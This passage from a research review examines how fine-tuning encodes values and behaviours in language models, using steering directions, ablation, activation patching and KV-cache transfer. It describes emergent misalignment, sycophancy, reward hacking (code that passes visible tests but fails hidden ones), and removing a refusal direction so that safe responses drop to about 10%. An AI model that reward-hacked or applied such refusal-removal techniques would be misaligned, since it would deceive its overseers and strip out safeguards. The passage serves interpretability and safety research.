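Researchers can also find and influence values without looking at attention heads. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2025) studied the ten values in Schwartz's theory, which include achievement, security and benevolence. They used instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models and 26,334 questions from real users. A language model sorted the models' responses by whether they expressed a given value, and human annotators agreed with it in 92% of cases.

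To get a direction for each value at each layer, the team then took the average residual stream of responses with the value and subtracted the average for responses without it. They did this once for ordinary responses and once for responses given under a system prompt that told the model what to care about. The two directions for each value overlapped but were not the same.

Adding a multiple of such a direction to the residual stream made the model express the value more. The researchers measured this with a standard questionnaire that asks respondents to rate, on a six-point scale, how similar they are to a described person. Directions from ordinary responses raised the score by an average of 1.74 points, and those from prompted responses raised it by 2.21. These averages cover English, Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean, although the researchers derived the directions from English text.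 To avoid damaging the model, they limited the strength so that its score on a broad knowledge test fell by less than five points.

The directions also shifted the model's answers to dilemmas in which two values conflict, though much less for some values than for others. This comes closer to showing a value commitment than most probing results do, because the same direction affects choices as well as descriptions and works across languages.

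Vocabulary may explain part of the effect. The prompted direction for achievement, for example, raises the probability of words such as "success", and a judge could mistake these words for a stronger commitment to the value. The directions from ordinary responses raised the probability of such keywords less. When the team compared the parts that both kinds of direction share, the ten values were arranged similarly to those in Schwartz's theory, with related values near each other. Keywords alone might produce some of this pattern, but one would also expect it if the directions carried information about the values themselves.

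To find weights that contribute to these directions, Han and colleagues looked for MLP neurons whose output vectors point towards a value's directions. Multiplying these neurons' activations made the models express the value more, especially when the neurons contributed to both the ordinary and the prompted direction.

Changing the output of the MLPs is enough to strengthen a value, but this does not show that only the MLPs are normally involved. The team focused on them partly because they hold most of a model's parameters, and did not run the same search on attention heads. Attention heads in later layers also read the altered residual stream and may be necessary for the effect.

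The value-head experiments have the opposite gap, since they searched only the heads. Both teams used Llama 3.1 8B, so their methods could be combined in one test. An experimenter could amplify the neurons for a value while masking the heads that best predict it. If the model still expressed the value more strongly, the neurons' effect would not depend on those heads. If the effect disappeared, the experimenter could then restore the heads' outputs while holding their attention patterns fixed, to see whether the neurons act by changing where the heads attend.

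## What the model already had before fine-tuning

Any claim that fine-tuning stored a value needs a comparison with the model before fine-tuning. For two of the stand-in behaviours, important parts already existed by then. The toxic MLP vectors in Lee and colleagues' GPT-2 experiments remain after DPO, and Gupta and colleagues trace sycophancy to attention heads that exist in base models.

### Making a fair comparison

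A base model and its chat version should be compared on the same text. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of text matters. They trained sparse autoencoders on base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of features and describes each activation as a sum of a few of them. Here the dictionary had 65,536 features, and each activation used 100. When the team kept the base model but switched from pretraining text to chat conversations, the share of variation that the dictionary missed rose by about 5%. Switching to the chat model added only another 2–3%. Someone who compared the base model on pretraining text with the chat model on conversations would have attributed both increases to fine-tuning.

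The Qwen models showed almost no rise at either step. Galichin and colleagues suspect that the Qwen base models had already trained on many conversations. A model with "base" in its name may therefore have learned some of an assistant's behaviour before the fine-tuning under study began.

The prompt format is harder to match. Chat prompts put special markers around the user's message, and many base models have never learned to interpret them. Galichin and colleagues gave the base model only the instruction and a line break, and read its activations at the line break. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues rewrote their prompts in the third person. They described a man called Alex who intends to cause harm, then had the base model continue a sentence about Alex finding a lost wallet, instead of telling the model to be evil and asking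 it what to do with the wallet.

Such rewording might change what the model represents, so the researchers also tried dialogues and short stories. They extracted a direction for evil from each format and tested it in all three. It made the text significantly more evil in eight of the nine combinations. Running the fine-tuned model in the base model's format is another useful check, because it shows whether a difference between the two models comes from the chat markers.

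The models should also face the same test items, and the experimenter should fix the list in advance. Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, studied what a model does when a text contradicts something it remembers. They scored the number of answers that follow the text, divided by the number that follow either the text or memory. This ratio can mislead when an intervention makes the model give neither answer, as in this invented example with 100 questions:

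| | Follows the text | Follows memory | Neither | Ratio | Share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40 | 40 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| After | 30 | 10 | 60 | 0.75 | 0.30 |

The ratio rises even though the model follows the text less often. In Gupta and Gupta's data, one estimate changed by a factor of four because the set of items shifted. They therefore used the same list of questions for every version of a model, made up of those the starting model could answer from memory (1,089 for the smallest model). When they intervened on activations, they divided by the number of questions on the full list.

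A comparison also needs to control for the effects of fine-tuning in general. When Gupta and Gupta fine-tuned a model on examples where the text conflicts with the model's memory, its ratio rose by 0.062. Fine-tuning on ordinary questions raised it by 0.025, so part of the gain did not come from the conflicts. However, their starting model was already instruction-tuned, so what they call pre-existing could come from that earlier fine-tuning. Only a comparison with the pretrained model would show whether it did.

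### Old mechanisms that fine-tuning strengthens

Early work on this question used models small enough for researchers to know exactly what the models could do. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) used software called Tracr to compile a program into a transformer's weights. The program counted one letter in a string. They then fine-tuned the model to count a different letter, using strings in which the two counts always differed by the same amount.

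If every training string has two more b's than a's, a model that already counts a's can count the b's by adding 2, but it will fail on any string that breaks the pattern. Jain and colleagues call such an added step a "wrapper". They also trained small transformers on strings from artificial grammars, so that the models learned their first ability through training rather than having it built in.

Three tests indicated that the old ability was still there under the wrapper:

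- Removing a few weights or neurons often brought it back.
- A linear probe could still read the old answer from the activations.
- A few steps of training on the original data revived it.

Experiments on a model trained on simple children's stories supported these results. If refusal works in the same way, a model that refuses to explain poisons still has the ability to explain them, and further training on an unrelated task could remove the refusal by accident.

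But fine-tuning stores the wrapper itself, often in a small number of weights, so finding a wrapper narrows the claim about values without refuting it. If the wrapper around harmful abilities were in the QK weights, an auditor would still want to look there. Jain and colleagues also found wrappers in cases where the model already had an ability relevant to the new task, a condition they deliberately set up in their experiments.

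In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) compared Llama-7B with three models fine-tuned from it. They described the contents of seven boxes in sentences such as "The apple is in box F", then had the models complete "Box F contains the". They identified 72 attention heads that Llama-7B uses for this task by replacing the signals between heads with signals from a scrambled version of the text. They then tested the same 72 heads in the fine-tuned models, replacing the output of each remaining head with its average and leaving all the MLPs in place.

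| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, 72 heads | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | Nothing | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Random sets of 72 heads scored almost zero, below the 0.14 expected from guessing among the seven objects. So the heads that perform this task in the original model also perform most of it in the fine-tuned models.

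The 72 heads work in four stages. The first group collects information about the text's layout, the second uses it to detect the position of the correct object, and the third carries that position to the last token. The fourth group attends to the object at that position and copies it. These heads receive the position through their queries, so they could attend more accurately after fine-tuning even if their own QK weights had stayed the same.

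To find out which stage had improved, Prakash and colleagues introduced cross-model activation patching. Ordinary activation patching uses one model and two prompts, whereas this method uses one prompt and two models:

1. Run the fine-tuned model on a prompt and record the outputs of a group of heads.
2. Run the base model on the same prompt, and replace the outputs of the same heads with the recorded ones.
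3. Compare the base model's accuracy with and without the replacement.

Llama-7B became as accurate as the fine-tuned models when given a fine-tuned model's outputs for the final group, and it improved substantially when given those for the heads that carry the position. The base model could evidently use the fine-tuned model's activations, so the two represent this information in similar ways.

The result for the final group doesn't show that fine-tuning improved those heads. They write the answer almost directly into the model's output, so their outputs would include any improvement from an earlier stage. The result for the position heads is more informative, because Llama's own final heads, with their old weights, found the right object more often once they received better position information. The changed-inputs account predicts this, though the better position information could come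 from new QK weights earlier in the model.

Gupta and Gupta extended the comparison to several kinds of training. They trained nine versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct: five with GRPO, three with SFT and one with DPO. They switched off each of the original model's 336 heads in turn and listed the eight that most affected whether it followed the text or its memory. They then repeated the search in six of the trained versions. The table shows three of those six.

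| Version | Ratio of answers that follow the text | Heads shared with the starting model's top eight |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.558 | |
| GRPO, rewarding correct answers | 0.569 | 8 |
| SFT on conflicts | 0.620 | 7 |
| DPO | 0.646 | 7 |

On a second dataset, the source of DPO's training pairs, DPO raised the ratio from 0.586 to 0.964. The same heads mattered most before and after training. None of them was among the top eight for recalling facts without a text, so this overlap isn't explained by a few heads mattering for every task.

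Before any fine-tuning, Gupta and Gupta also computed a direction in the residual stream by taking the model's average activation when it followed the text and subtracting the average when it followed memory. Each fine-tuned version had its own, very similar direction. In the first fifth of DPO training, the ratio on the second dataset rose from 0.577 to 0.932, while the direction's cosine similarity to the original stayed at or above 0.97.

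Subtracting the original direction from the DPO model lowered the share of answers that followed the text to 0.43, compared with 0.70 when a random direction was subtracted. In the model trained on conflicts, the share fell to 0.27, well below the starting model's 0.47. Subtraction therefore disabled more than the training had added, so adding the direction to the starting model is a better test of what training did. Adding it reproduced 35% of DPO's gain without noticeable side effects, so amplifying this one direction explains some of the gain but leaves most of it unexplained. Gupta and Gupta point out that finding a stable direction and a stable set of heads doesn't rule out new computation elsewhere.

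### Traits and values across the training of Olmo 3

Moskvoretskii and colleagues studied four character traits that are closer to values than a tendency to follow a text over memory: evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor. They used Olmo 3 7B, whose public checkpoints include some from pretraining. At each of 17 points in pretraining, they had the model write text with and without each trait and used another model to discard failed or incoherent attempts. They then subtracted the average activations for text without the trait from those for text with it, which gave a "persona vector" for the trait. They added this vector to the residual stream to test whether new text showed more of the trait.

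Some of these vectors worked after only 0.22% of pretraining. They may exist even earlier, but the method can't find them until the model can write coherent text. The traits developed at different speeds: evil was near its full strength by about 12 billion tokens, while humour was still barely effective at the end of pretraining. Vectors from early in pretraining could still steer the final model after SFT, DPO and RLVR.

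A vector can work throughout training and still change. The earliest ones had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining, and the evil text the model wrote became more sadistic over time. In a second model, Apertus-8B, the traits were also present at the earliest available checkpoint, but most of the earlier evil vectors had almost no effect on the fine-tuned version. Pretraining clearly gave both models some representation of these traits, but it is less certain whether fine-tuning used exactly that representation.

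A behavioural study of the same Olmo model measured the values it expresses after each stage. The test has 43,960 questions, each of which forces an implicit choice between two of 265 values. Another model judged how strongly each answer favoured either value. The study then gave every value $a$ a score $s_a$, chosen so that

$$P(a \text{ wins against } b) = \frac{e^{s_a}}{e^{s_a} + e^{s_b}}$$

fits the outcomes as well as possible. Comparing the scores from successive checkpoints shows which values rose and fell.

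| Stage | Values expressed in answers | Effect of adding persona vectors |
|---|---|---|
| SFT for instructions | Large change, towards caution | Weaker for impolite, stronger for the other three |
| DPO | Large change, away from caution | Weaker for evil and sycophantic |
| RLVR | Smallest change | Slightly weaker |

An earlier round of SFT on written reasoning changed the values less than the later SFT on instructions did. These results fit the expectation that a model gets its values mainly from SFT and DPO.

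DPO made the model less cautious but also harder to push towards evil. Both results can hold because the two measures track different things. A model that helps with a risky request because the user wants an answer has become less cautious without becoming malicious. The change between the base model and SFT is also hard to interpret, because a base model will often comply with a harmful request merely by continuing the text, which is little evidence of its priorities.

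The 265 changes in the ranking are not independent. In many models, a value's score depends heavily on whether the answers that express it are refusals. A model that starts to refuse more will therefore score higher on privacy, child safety and intellectual property at the same time. On a version of the test designed to avoid refusals, scores for safety-related values still tended to rise and fall together.

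### How values can shift while mechanisms stay

A small change in how much an existing signal counts can produce this kind of broad shift. Suppose a model already represents how dangerous a request is, $d$, and how much the user wants an answer, $h$. It refuses with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(ad - h)}}$$

where $a$ is the weight it gives to danger. Fine-tuning raises $a$ from 0.5 to 1.5 and changes nothing else. With $h = 2$ throughout, the model's refusals change as follows:

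| Request | $d$ | Refusals before | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0 | 12% | 12% |
| Borderline | 1 | 18% | 38% |
| Dangerous | 2 | 27% | 73% |

A test of expressed values would show that the model's priority had changed from helpfulness to safety. Probes for $d$ and $h$ would give the same results on both models. The number $a$ could be in a head's QK weights, its OV weights or an MLP. So evidence that fine-tuning reuses old mechanisms counts against new encoding but is compatible with re-weighting in the QK weights.

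Fine-tuning can also make an existing feature respond to different texts, which Galichin and colleagues call feature drift. They looked at tokens where the base and chat models' activations clearly differed (a cosine similarity below 0.9), which were 13–17% of all tokens, depending on the layer. The base model's dictionary could still describe the chat model's activations at these tokens, but only 10–50% of the features active in either model at a given token were active in both.

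Galichin and colleagues then applied this to refusal in Gemma-2-2B. Earlier work had found a single direction that controls whether the chat model refuses. They tried to rebuild it from the 64 dictionary features that, in the chat model, responded most to harmful instructions relative to harmless ones. Removing the rebuilt direction from the chat model's activations lowered the share of safe responses from almost 100% to about 10%, as much as removing the original direction did. When they chose the 64 features by their response in the base model instead, the share fell only to about 70%. The two sets shared only five features.

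The base model's dictionary contains features that can control refusal, but harmful requests do not activate them in the same way before fine-tuning. Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning repurposes old features. But the rebuilt direction is a rough copy. Its cosine similarity to the original is 0.51, which leaves about three-quarters of the original's squared length unexplained. A dictionary with far more features than the residual stream has dimensions can also describe combinations that the base model never used.

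Even if every feature existed before fine-tuning, the link from harmful requests to these particular features seems to be new. Changes to the QK weights could create this link by making a head attend to signs of danger that it didn't attend to before. Changes to an MLP could also create it, and the experiment does not distinguish between the two.

### Evidence that fine-tuning builds something new

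When Prakash and colleagues repeated their search for the box-contents circuit from scratch in the two models trained on arithmetic, they found circuits of 175 heads, which included most of the original 72. The additional heads did the same kinds of work as the original ones, so the method of solving the task had not changed. But fine-tuning had added about a hundred heads to the circuit, and some of them may have acquired new QK weights for this task.

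Other researchers report that fine-tuning adds new features. Galichin and colleagues cite crosscoder work that found features for apologies and tool use specific to instruction-tuned models. Sinha and colleagues also used crosscoders and found signs that KTO adds a few features to those already present. These findings depend on the learned dictionary, because a feature that looks new may combine old ones that the method failed to separate.

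The best evidence against simple reuse comes from Chen and colleagues, who tested whether a map of a mechanism stays useful during fine-tuning. They found the 800 weight matrices that mattered most for a task before fine-tuning, then fine-tuned only those. On arithmetic, this worked no better than training 800 random matrices with the same mix of attention and MLP matrices. They then fine-tuned a copy of the model without restrictions, mapped the mechanism in that copy, and used the new map to choose which matrices to train in the original model. This worked much better, so the matrices that matter after fine-tuning partly differ from those that mattered before.

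The attention part of the maps changed more for tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence or reversing a list than for recalling facts. Chen and colleagues argue that methods for editing facts have looked reliable because the MLPs behind those facts change so little. If a value works more like a skill than a fact, an old map of the attention heads behind it could mislead an auditor.

A map can change without the model learning anything. On the arithmetic task, accuracy never rose above its level before fine-tuning, whether the team trained all the weights, the 800 chosen matrices or the 800 random ones. Some of the change may be a side effect of training on two tasks at once, since the team also required the model to keep answering general science questions.

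The conflict with Gupta and Gupta's stable heads also comes partly from how the studies measure change. Chen and colleagues add up the changes in every connection's effect. If fine-tuning doubled each effect, their measure would show a large change, but the list of the eight most important heads would stay the same. A mechanism can therefore keep its main parts while its strength changes a lot, so a comparison for a real value would need to report changes in both.

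## Removing heads and moving activations between models

A change in the map of a mechanism may not affect behaviour, so researchers also intervene on a trained model while it runs. They remove a component's output, or replace it with the same component's output from another run or model, and check whether the behaviour changes. These interventions don't change the weights. They can show which heads, layers or tokens a behaviour depends on, but tracing that dependence to the query-key (QK) weights takes further work.

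### What ablation and patching can establish

Ablation takes a component out of the computation in three steps:

1. Run the model on a set of prompts and measure the behaviour, such as the share of requests it refuses.
2. Run it again on the same prompts, overwriting the component's output with zeros or with its average over many prompts.
3. Compare the two measurements.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, slightly prefer replacing an activation with its average to setting it to zero, because zero has no special meaning for an activation. But both methods remove all the information the component carries. In one of their examples, a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Its activations carry the information that the text is in English, that it concerns the Colosseum and that it states a location. If removing a head makes the model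 answer wrongly, the loss of any of this information could be the reason.

Activation patching is more selective, because the replacement comes from a prompt that differs in one chosen respect:

1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite one component's activation with the saved one.
3. Measure how far the model's preference moves from "Rome" to "Paris".

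The experimenter repeats this for every component of interest. A large shift means the component carries information about the landmark. If the first prompt were an Italian translation of the second, the same steps would find components that track the language. Patching therefore detects only components that carry information about what differs between the two runs. Patching between two harmful requests could miss a component that responds the same way to all harmful requests.

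The direction of the copying also matters. Call a run "clean" if it shows the behaviour and "corrupted" if it does not. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the original was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that these tests can disagree. Suppose a component C produces the answer from the outputs of A and B:

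| How C works | Copying clean A into the corrupted run | Copying corrupted A into the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | No effect | Breaks the behaviour |
| C needs either A or B | Restores the behaviour | No effect |

An experimenter who copied in only one direction would miss A in one of the two cases. The same logic applies when the runs use one prompt and two models, as in Prakash and colleagues' cross-model patching. For a behaviour that fine-tuning introduced, the possible conclusions are:

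| Intervention | If the behaviour changes | If it does not change |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate a head in the fine-tuned model | The model needs something the head writes, whether old or new | The head is irrelevant, or another component takes over |
| Put the base model's activation into the fine-tuned model | The behaviour needs what fine-tuning changed in this activation | That change is irrelevant, or other changes are enough without it |
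| Put the fine-tuned model's activation into the base model | The changed activation is enough to produce some of the behaviour | That change is irrelevant, or it works only together with others |

Some models have backup heads, which have little effect until another head is removed and then replace part of that head's effect. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backup heads made up for about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, removing a head that normally adds 2 to the logit of a refusal would lower the logit by only 0.6. A small effect from removing a head is therefore weak evidence that the head is unimportant.

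Tests of sufficiency can mislead too, because a late component's output already depends on earlier ones. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the probability of "Prize". Restoring the neuron's output restores the answer, even though the model normally needs the head as well. Path patching can separate such steps by letting a replaced activation affect only one chosen later component.

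### Disturbing a head's attention or its output

Most ablations remove a head's whole output, as Ma and colleagues nearly did when they masked value heads. *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compared two more specific changes in Llama-2-7b-chat, an older chat model. One altered a head's QK weights so that it could not single out any token, and the other altered its V weights so that its output was almost zero.

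Disturbing the QK weights of heads that mattered across a set of harmful requests severely weakened refusal, while disturbing their V weights had almost no effect. For heads that mattered for one request, disturbing either the QK or the V weights weakened refusal, though disturbing the QK weights usually weakened it more. Zhou and colleagues conclude that these heads help the model refuse by extracting information about harm from the prompt.

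The contrast seems to favour the claim about QK weights, but it may instead show that a wrong signal does more damage than a missing one. When a head writes almost nothing, where it attends has almost no effect, so if refusal survives, the model can do without that head's contribution. A head with disturbed QK weights still writes at full strength, but it now writes a blend of everything in the prompt, which later layers may be unable to interpret.

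The comparison is also imperfect because the heads that ranked highest were largely different under the two disturbances. The disturbed QK weights match neither the base model's nor the aligned model's, so the contrast is no evidence of what fine-tuning changed in the QK weights. Results conflict in later studies on whether removing a few heads weakens refusal at all. Srivastava and Panda (2026), in *Attention Is Where You Attack*, found that removing them left refusal almost unchanged.

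### Patching whole layers in a small model

Instead of disturbing a model, an experimenter can replace part of it with what fine-tuning produced. Chaudhury did this one layer at a time with Llama-3.2-1B, a model with 1 billion parameters and 16 layers, and its public instruction-tuned version. The test used 80 pairs of responses from Anthropic's human-preference data. For a prompt $x$ with preferred response $y^+$ and rejected response $y^-$, the measure was the margin

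$$m = \log p(y^+ \mid x) - \log p(y^- \mid x)$$

Putting the tuned model's activations into the base model raised the margin, mostly in the middle layers. Doing the reverse changed it very little. Replacing activations with random noise, or with the model's own activations, had almost no effect. Chaudhury also ran a regression to find the layers where the distance between the two models' activations predicts the gain in the margin, and found only layer 8, counting from zero.

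Chaudhury concludes that alignment is localized in the middle of the network. But a peak at layer 8 could come from changes to any of the first nine layers (0 to 8), because the residual stream after layer 8 contains the output of all of them. Replacing the whole stream at that point would amount to joining the tuned model's first nine layers to the base model's last seven.

The small effect of patching late layers is puzzling, because replacing the whole residual stream after the last layer would give the base model almost exactly the tuned model's output. The two models may barely differ in margin on these pairs, in which case the middle-layer patches pushed the base model well past the tuned one. Alternatively, the replacement may have covered only part of the stream.

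Other details also weaken the result:

- The regression coefficient for layer 8 is negative (−0.18), so the gain was smaller for pairs on which the two models' activations differed more. One would expect the opposite if the difference caused the gain.
- In another test, four components of the tuned activations raised the margin by 161.6 on average, compared with 160.3 for the full activations. If these are natural logarithms, the patch multiplied the odds of the preferred response by about $10^{69}$. So large a factor suggests that it disrupted the scoring of one of the responses.
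- Chaudhury credits those four components with about 15% of the variance in one place and 98.6% in another. The tuned model also appears once as the product of supervised fine-tuning and once as the product of DPO.

Chaudhury acknowledges that the evidence is narrow because it comes from one small model pair and part of one dataset. The result justifies little more than looking at middle layers first.

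### Heads shared by three misaligned models

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* studies individual heads and measures what the models write. It uses three LoRA fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. All three became broadly misaligned. On 168 prompts outside their training topics, 27% to 35% of their answers were misaligned.

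To find the heads responsible for misalignment, the researchers first computed a misalignment direction for each fine-tuned model. They took the model's average residual stream over 50 misaligned responses and subtracted its average over 50 aligned responses to the same prompts. They then patched the output of one fine-tuned head at a time into the base model. Each head's score was the increase in cosine similarity, at layer 23, between the misalignment direction and the base model's residual stream at the last prompt token.

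Of the 368 heads scored in the earlier layers, three ranked in the top five for all three fine-tuned models: two in layer 21 and one in layer 18. If each top five were a random draw, the expected number of shared heads would be about 0.001. But the three searches were not independent, because they started from the same base model and used the same 50 pairs of responses, all written by the medical model. Heads just below layer 23 might also score well after any fine-tuning. Ranking the heads of a harmlessly fine-tuned model in the same way would test that.

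In the causal test, the researchers replaced the outputs of each fine-tuned model's top five heads, as it wrote its answers, with those the base model would have produced for the same text. As a control, they did the same with ten random sets of heads, matched to the top five by layer. Another model judged the answers, and only coherent ones could count as misaligned.

| Fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers | Selected heads restored | Random heads restored (average) |
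|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Risky financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

In all three models, restoring the selected heads lowered misalignment more than restoring any of the ten random sets, and it did not make the answers less coherent. The effect was weakest in the medical model. This fits an earlier measurement, in which putting all five fine-tuned outputs into the base model together closed about 22% of the gap along the misalignment direction for the medical model, compared with 48% for finance and 52% for sports.

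These percentages come from only nine test prompts. Each model wrote 16 answers per prompt, for a total of 144, but answers to the same prompt tend to be alike. If a model stopped giving misaligned answers to one prompt that had always produced them, the rate would fall by 11 percentage points. The medical model's drop of 16 points could therefore come from as few as two prompts. The drops for the finance and sports models are too large to come from only one or two prompts. However, the nine prompts produced more misalignment than the wider set of 168, so this test can't establish how large the drops would be on ordinary questions.

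A further experiment moved the outputs of the three shared heads from one fine-tuned model to another and measured the recipient's preference between fixed aligned and misaligned responses. The donor's outputs recovered between 59% and 119% of the effect of the recipient's own heads, so the heads seem to function similarly in all three models.

These experiments don't isolate the effect of the QK weights, because LoRA changed all four of each head's matrices and also changed the head's inputs by altering earlier layers. The selected heads are in layers 17 to 22, so at least 17 altered layers precede each one. Even a change confined to one early MLP, such as a rank-one adapter, would alter these heads' outputs.

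### Moving the processed prompt between models

Loos and Eberle divide the computation by time instead of by component. In their KV-cache patching, one model reads the prompt and another writes the answer. They tested 12 fine-tuning tasks on Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama 3.1 8B, with 20 answers to each of 43 to 150 prompts. The tasks fall into three classes:

- Four conventions: always answering in German, writing without capital letters, refusing harmless requests, and reasoning step by step when the prompt asks for only a number.
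- Four dispositions: emergent misalignment from medical, financial or sports advice, and sycophancy. For sycophancy, the models learned to endorse a user's claims about geography, and the test used false claims about other subjects.
- Four capabilities: extracting records in a house format, parsing requests into a formal notation, and transcribing Georgian and Hungarian words into phonetic symbols.

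They varied how much of the cache they moved. The smallest transfer covered every prompt token except the last, the next covered the whole prompt, and the largest also covered the answer as the model wrote it. With LoRA at a moderate learning rate, the typical results were:

| Class | Base model with the fine-tuned model's cache | Fine-tuned model with the base model's cache |
|---|---|---|
| Conventions | Mostly shows the behaviour | Mostly loses it |
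| Dispositions | Shows much of the behaviour once the transfer includes the last prompt token | Mostly loses it |
| Capabilities | Mostly lacks the behaviour | Mostly keeps it |

The Qwen2.5 model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time, while the base model never did. With the largest transfer, the base model's rate rose to 4.8%. Sycophancy depended more than other behaviours on also moving the cache for the answer. The fine-tuned Llama model kept reasoning step by step even with the base model's cache, but the base model already did this fairly often.

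Loos and Eberle also checked whether the transfers had damaged the text. Another model rated the answers about as coherent as those of unmodified models on the tasks it judged. The main exception was the parsing task, where a fine-tuned model using the base model's cache for both prompt and answer produced repetitive text in 17% to 41% of cases. Some of the ability lost on that task was therefore due to broken output rather than a return to the base model's behaviour.

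The capabilities probably don't transfer because the model needs the learned details while it writes. The parsing task uses 117 labels for intentions and 77 for parts of a request, which appear only in the training data. A base model given a cache that indicates it should parse the request still doesn't know how to write the labels. Other researchers have trained caches that carry reasoning skills about as well as fine-tuning does, so Loos and Eberle treat their result as describing what ordinary fine-tuning puts into the cache, not as a limit on what a cache can hold.

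Earlier work reused caches to save computation. *DroidSpeak (2024)* reports that passing a whole cache from one model to another greatly reduced the receiving model's accuracy, though the receiving model remained more accurate than the one that supplied the cache. Only a few layers were sensitive to the reuse. In those experiments, accuracy depended on both how the prompt was processed and which model generated the answer.

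After activations are moved from the fine-tuned model into the base model, the base model writes the answer with its own, unchanged query weights. If it still shows a disposition, the disposition does not need new query weights while the answer is being written. New query and key weights could still have mattered when the fine-tuned model read the prompt.

The pattern also fits evidence that fine-tuning often draws on abilities the model already has. Prompting alone could produce many of these behaviours in the base model, including all four conventions. Loos and Eberle suggest that LoRA may work like an instruction written into the model's representation of the prompt, activating behaviour the base model can already produce.

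### Why a few template tokens matter

The markers around a user's message, often together with a default system prompt, form the chat template. To find out which tokens carry a behaviour, Loos and Eberle moved the cache one token at a time. After moving the first $k$ tokens, they compared the receiving model's predictions with those of both original models:

$$s(k) = \frac{D_B(k)}{D_B(k) + D_F(k)}$$

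Here $D_B$ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the patched model's predictions and the base model's, and $D_F$ is the same for the fine-tuned model. This divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The score is 0 when the predictions match the base model and 1 when they match the fine-tuned model. If $D_B$ were 0.3 and $D_F$ were 0.1, the score would be 0.75. The score is a rough guide, because a patch that pushes the predictions away from both models also changes it.

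The score rose in a few jumps. In Qwen2.5, some behaviours moved towards the fine-tuned model as soon as the transfer reached certain tokens in the template and system prompt, including the model's own name. The user's message usually added little. The markers before the answer added more, especially the last one, which produced a large jump for dispositions. Qwen3.5 has no default system prompt. Its scores for conventions and dispositions were still between 0.02 and 0.17 after the whole user message, and nearly all of their shift came from the last few template tokens.

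These tokens were the same in every training example, so fine-tuning could attach a behaviour to them instead of to the topic of the training data. The behaviour would then appear in conversations on any topic, because the same tokens appear in every later conversation.

This is close to the "piggyback hypothesis", which Jiachen Zhao and colleagues propose in a paper for the 2026 NeurIPS conference. As Loos and Eberle describe it, the hypothesis is that emergent misalignment reaches unrelated questions through the cache. Zhao's team gave misaligned models the base model's cache for every token before the user's question, and the models became aligned again. After the same replacement, a model trained to give terse answers wrote long ones. Keeping the keys and V vectors of template tokens close to the base model's during training also reduced the unwanted spread.

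An overlapping team then studied why some behaviours spread and others do not. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B on four behaviours under 15 different system prompts, which gave 120 models. One behaviour was mentioning goblins in every answer. Another was reward hacking, in this case writing code that passes the visible tests but fails hidden ones. The team defined a behaviour's narrowness as

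$$\Delta = B(\text{training prompt}) - \text{average of } B(\text{other prompts})$$

where $B$ is how strongly the model shows the behaviour under a given system prompt. A model that mentions goblins in 90% of answers under its training prompt and in 30% under others has a narrowness of 60 percentage points (these numbers are invented).

For goblin mentions and reward hacking, the team replaced the fine-tuned model's residual stream at one layer with the base model's. They did this either at the system prompt and the marker that opens the user's turn, or at the marker that opens the model's turn. Narrow behaviours depended more on the system prompt and user marker, and broad behaviours depended more on the model marker. Patching in this direction tests only whether the fine-tuned activations at those tokens are necessary for the behaviour, so it does not show that they are enough to produce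 it.

The team also compared the base model's average activations under each system prompt with those under its default prompt. The more they differed, the narrower the behaviour was after fine-tuning with that prompt, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. Zhao and colleagues infer that the model has a default persona that influences it in every context, so fine-tuning that alters this persona affects behaviour everywhere.

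They also tested this by changing the training. Fine-tuning first under the default prompt made behaviours learned later under other prompts spread more widely. In reinforcement learning, a penalty for departing from a reference persona lowered reward hacking from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt tested, and the model kept its accuracy gains.

These results make it harder to use generality as a test for values. A behaviour can appear across every topic because the model has learned something abstract, such as a willingness to cause harm, or because it has linked the behaviour to a marker that every conversation contains. Testing the same model with a different prompt format would help distinguish these explanations.

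### Stronger training and the limits of the cache

How much a fine-tuned model relies on its cache depends on how strongly it was trained. Loos and Eberle trained the Qwen2.5 models that answer in German with different learning rates, which set the size of each training step. They then gave those models the base model's cache for every prompt token except the last.

| Fine-tuning method | Learning rate | German answers with the base model's cache |
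|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 0.00001 | About 0% |
| LoRA | 0.0001 | 64% |
| LoRA | 0.0002 | 86% |
| All weights | 0.000001 | About 0% |
| All weights | 0.00001 | 60–62% |
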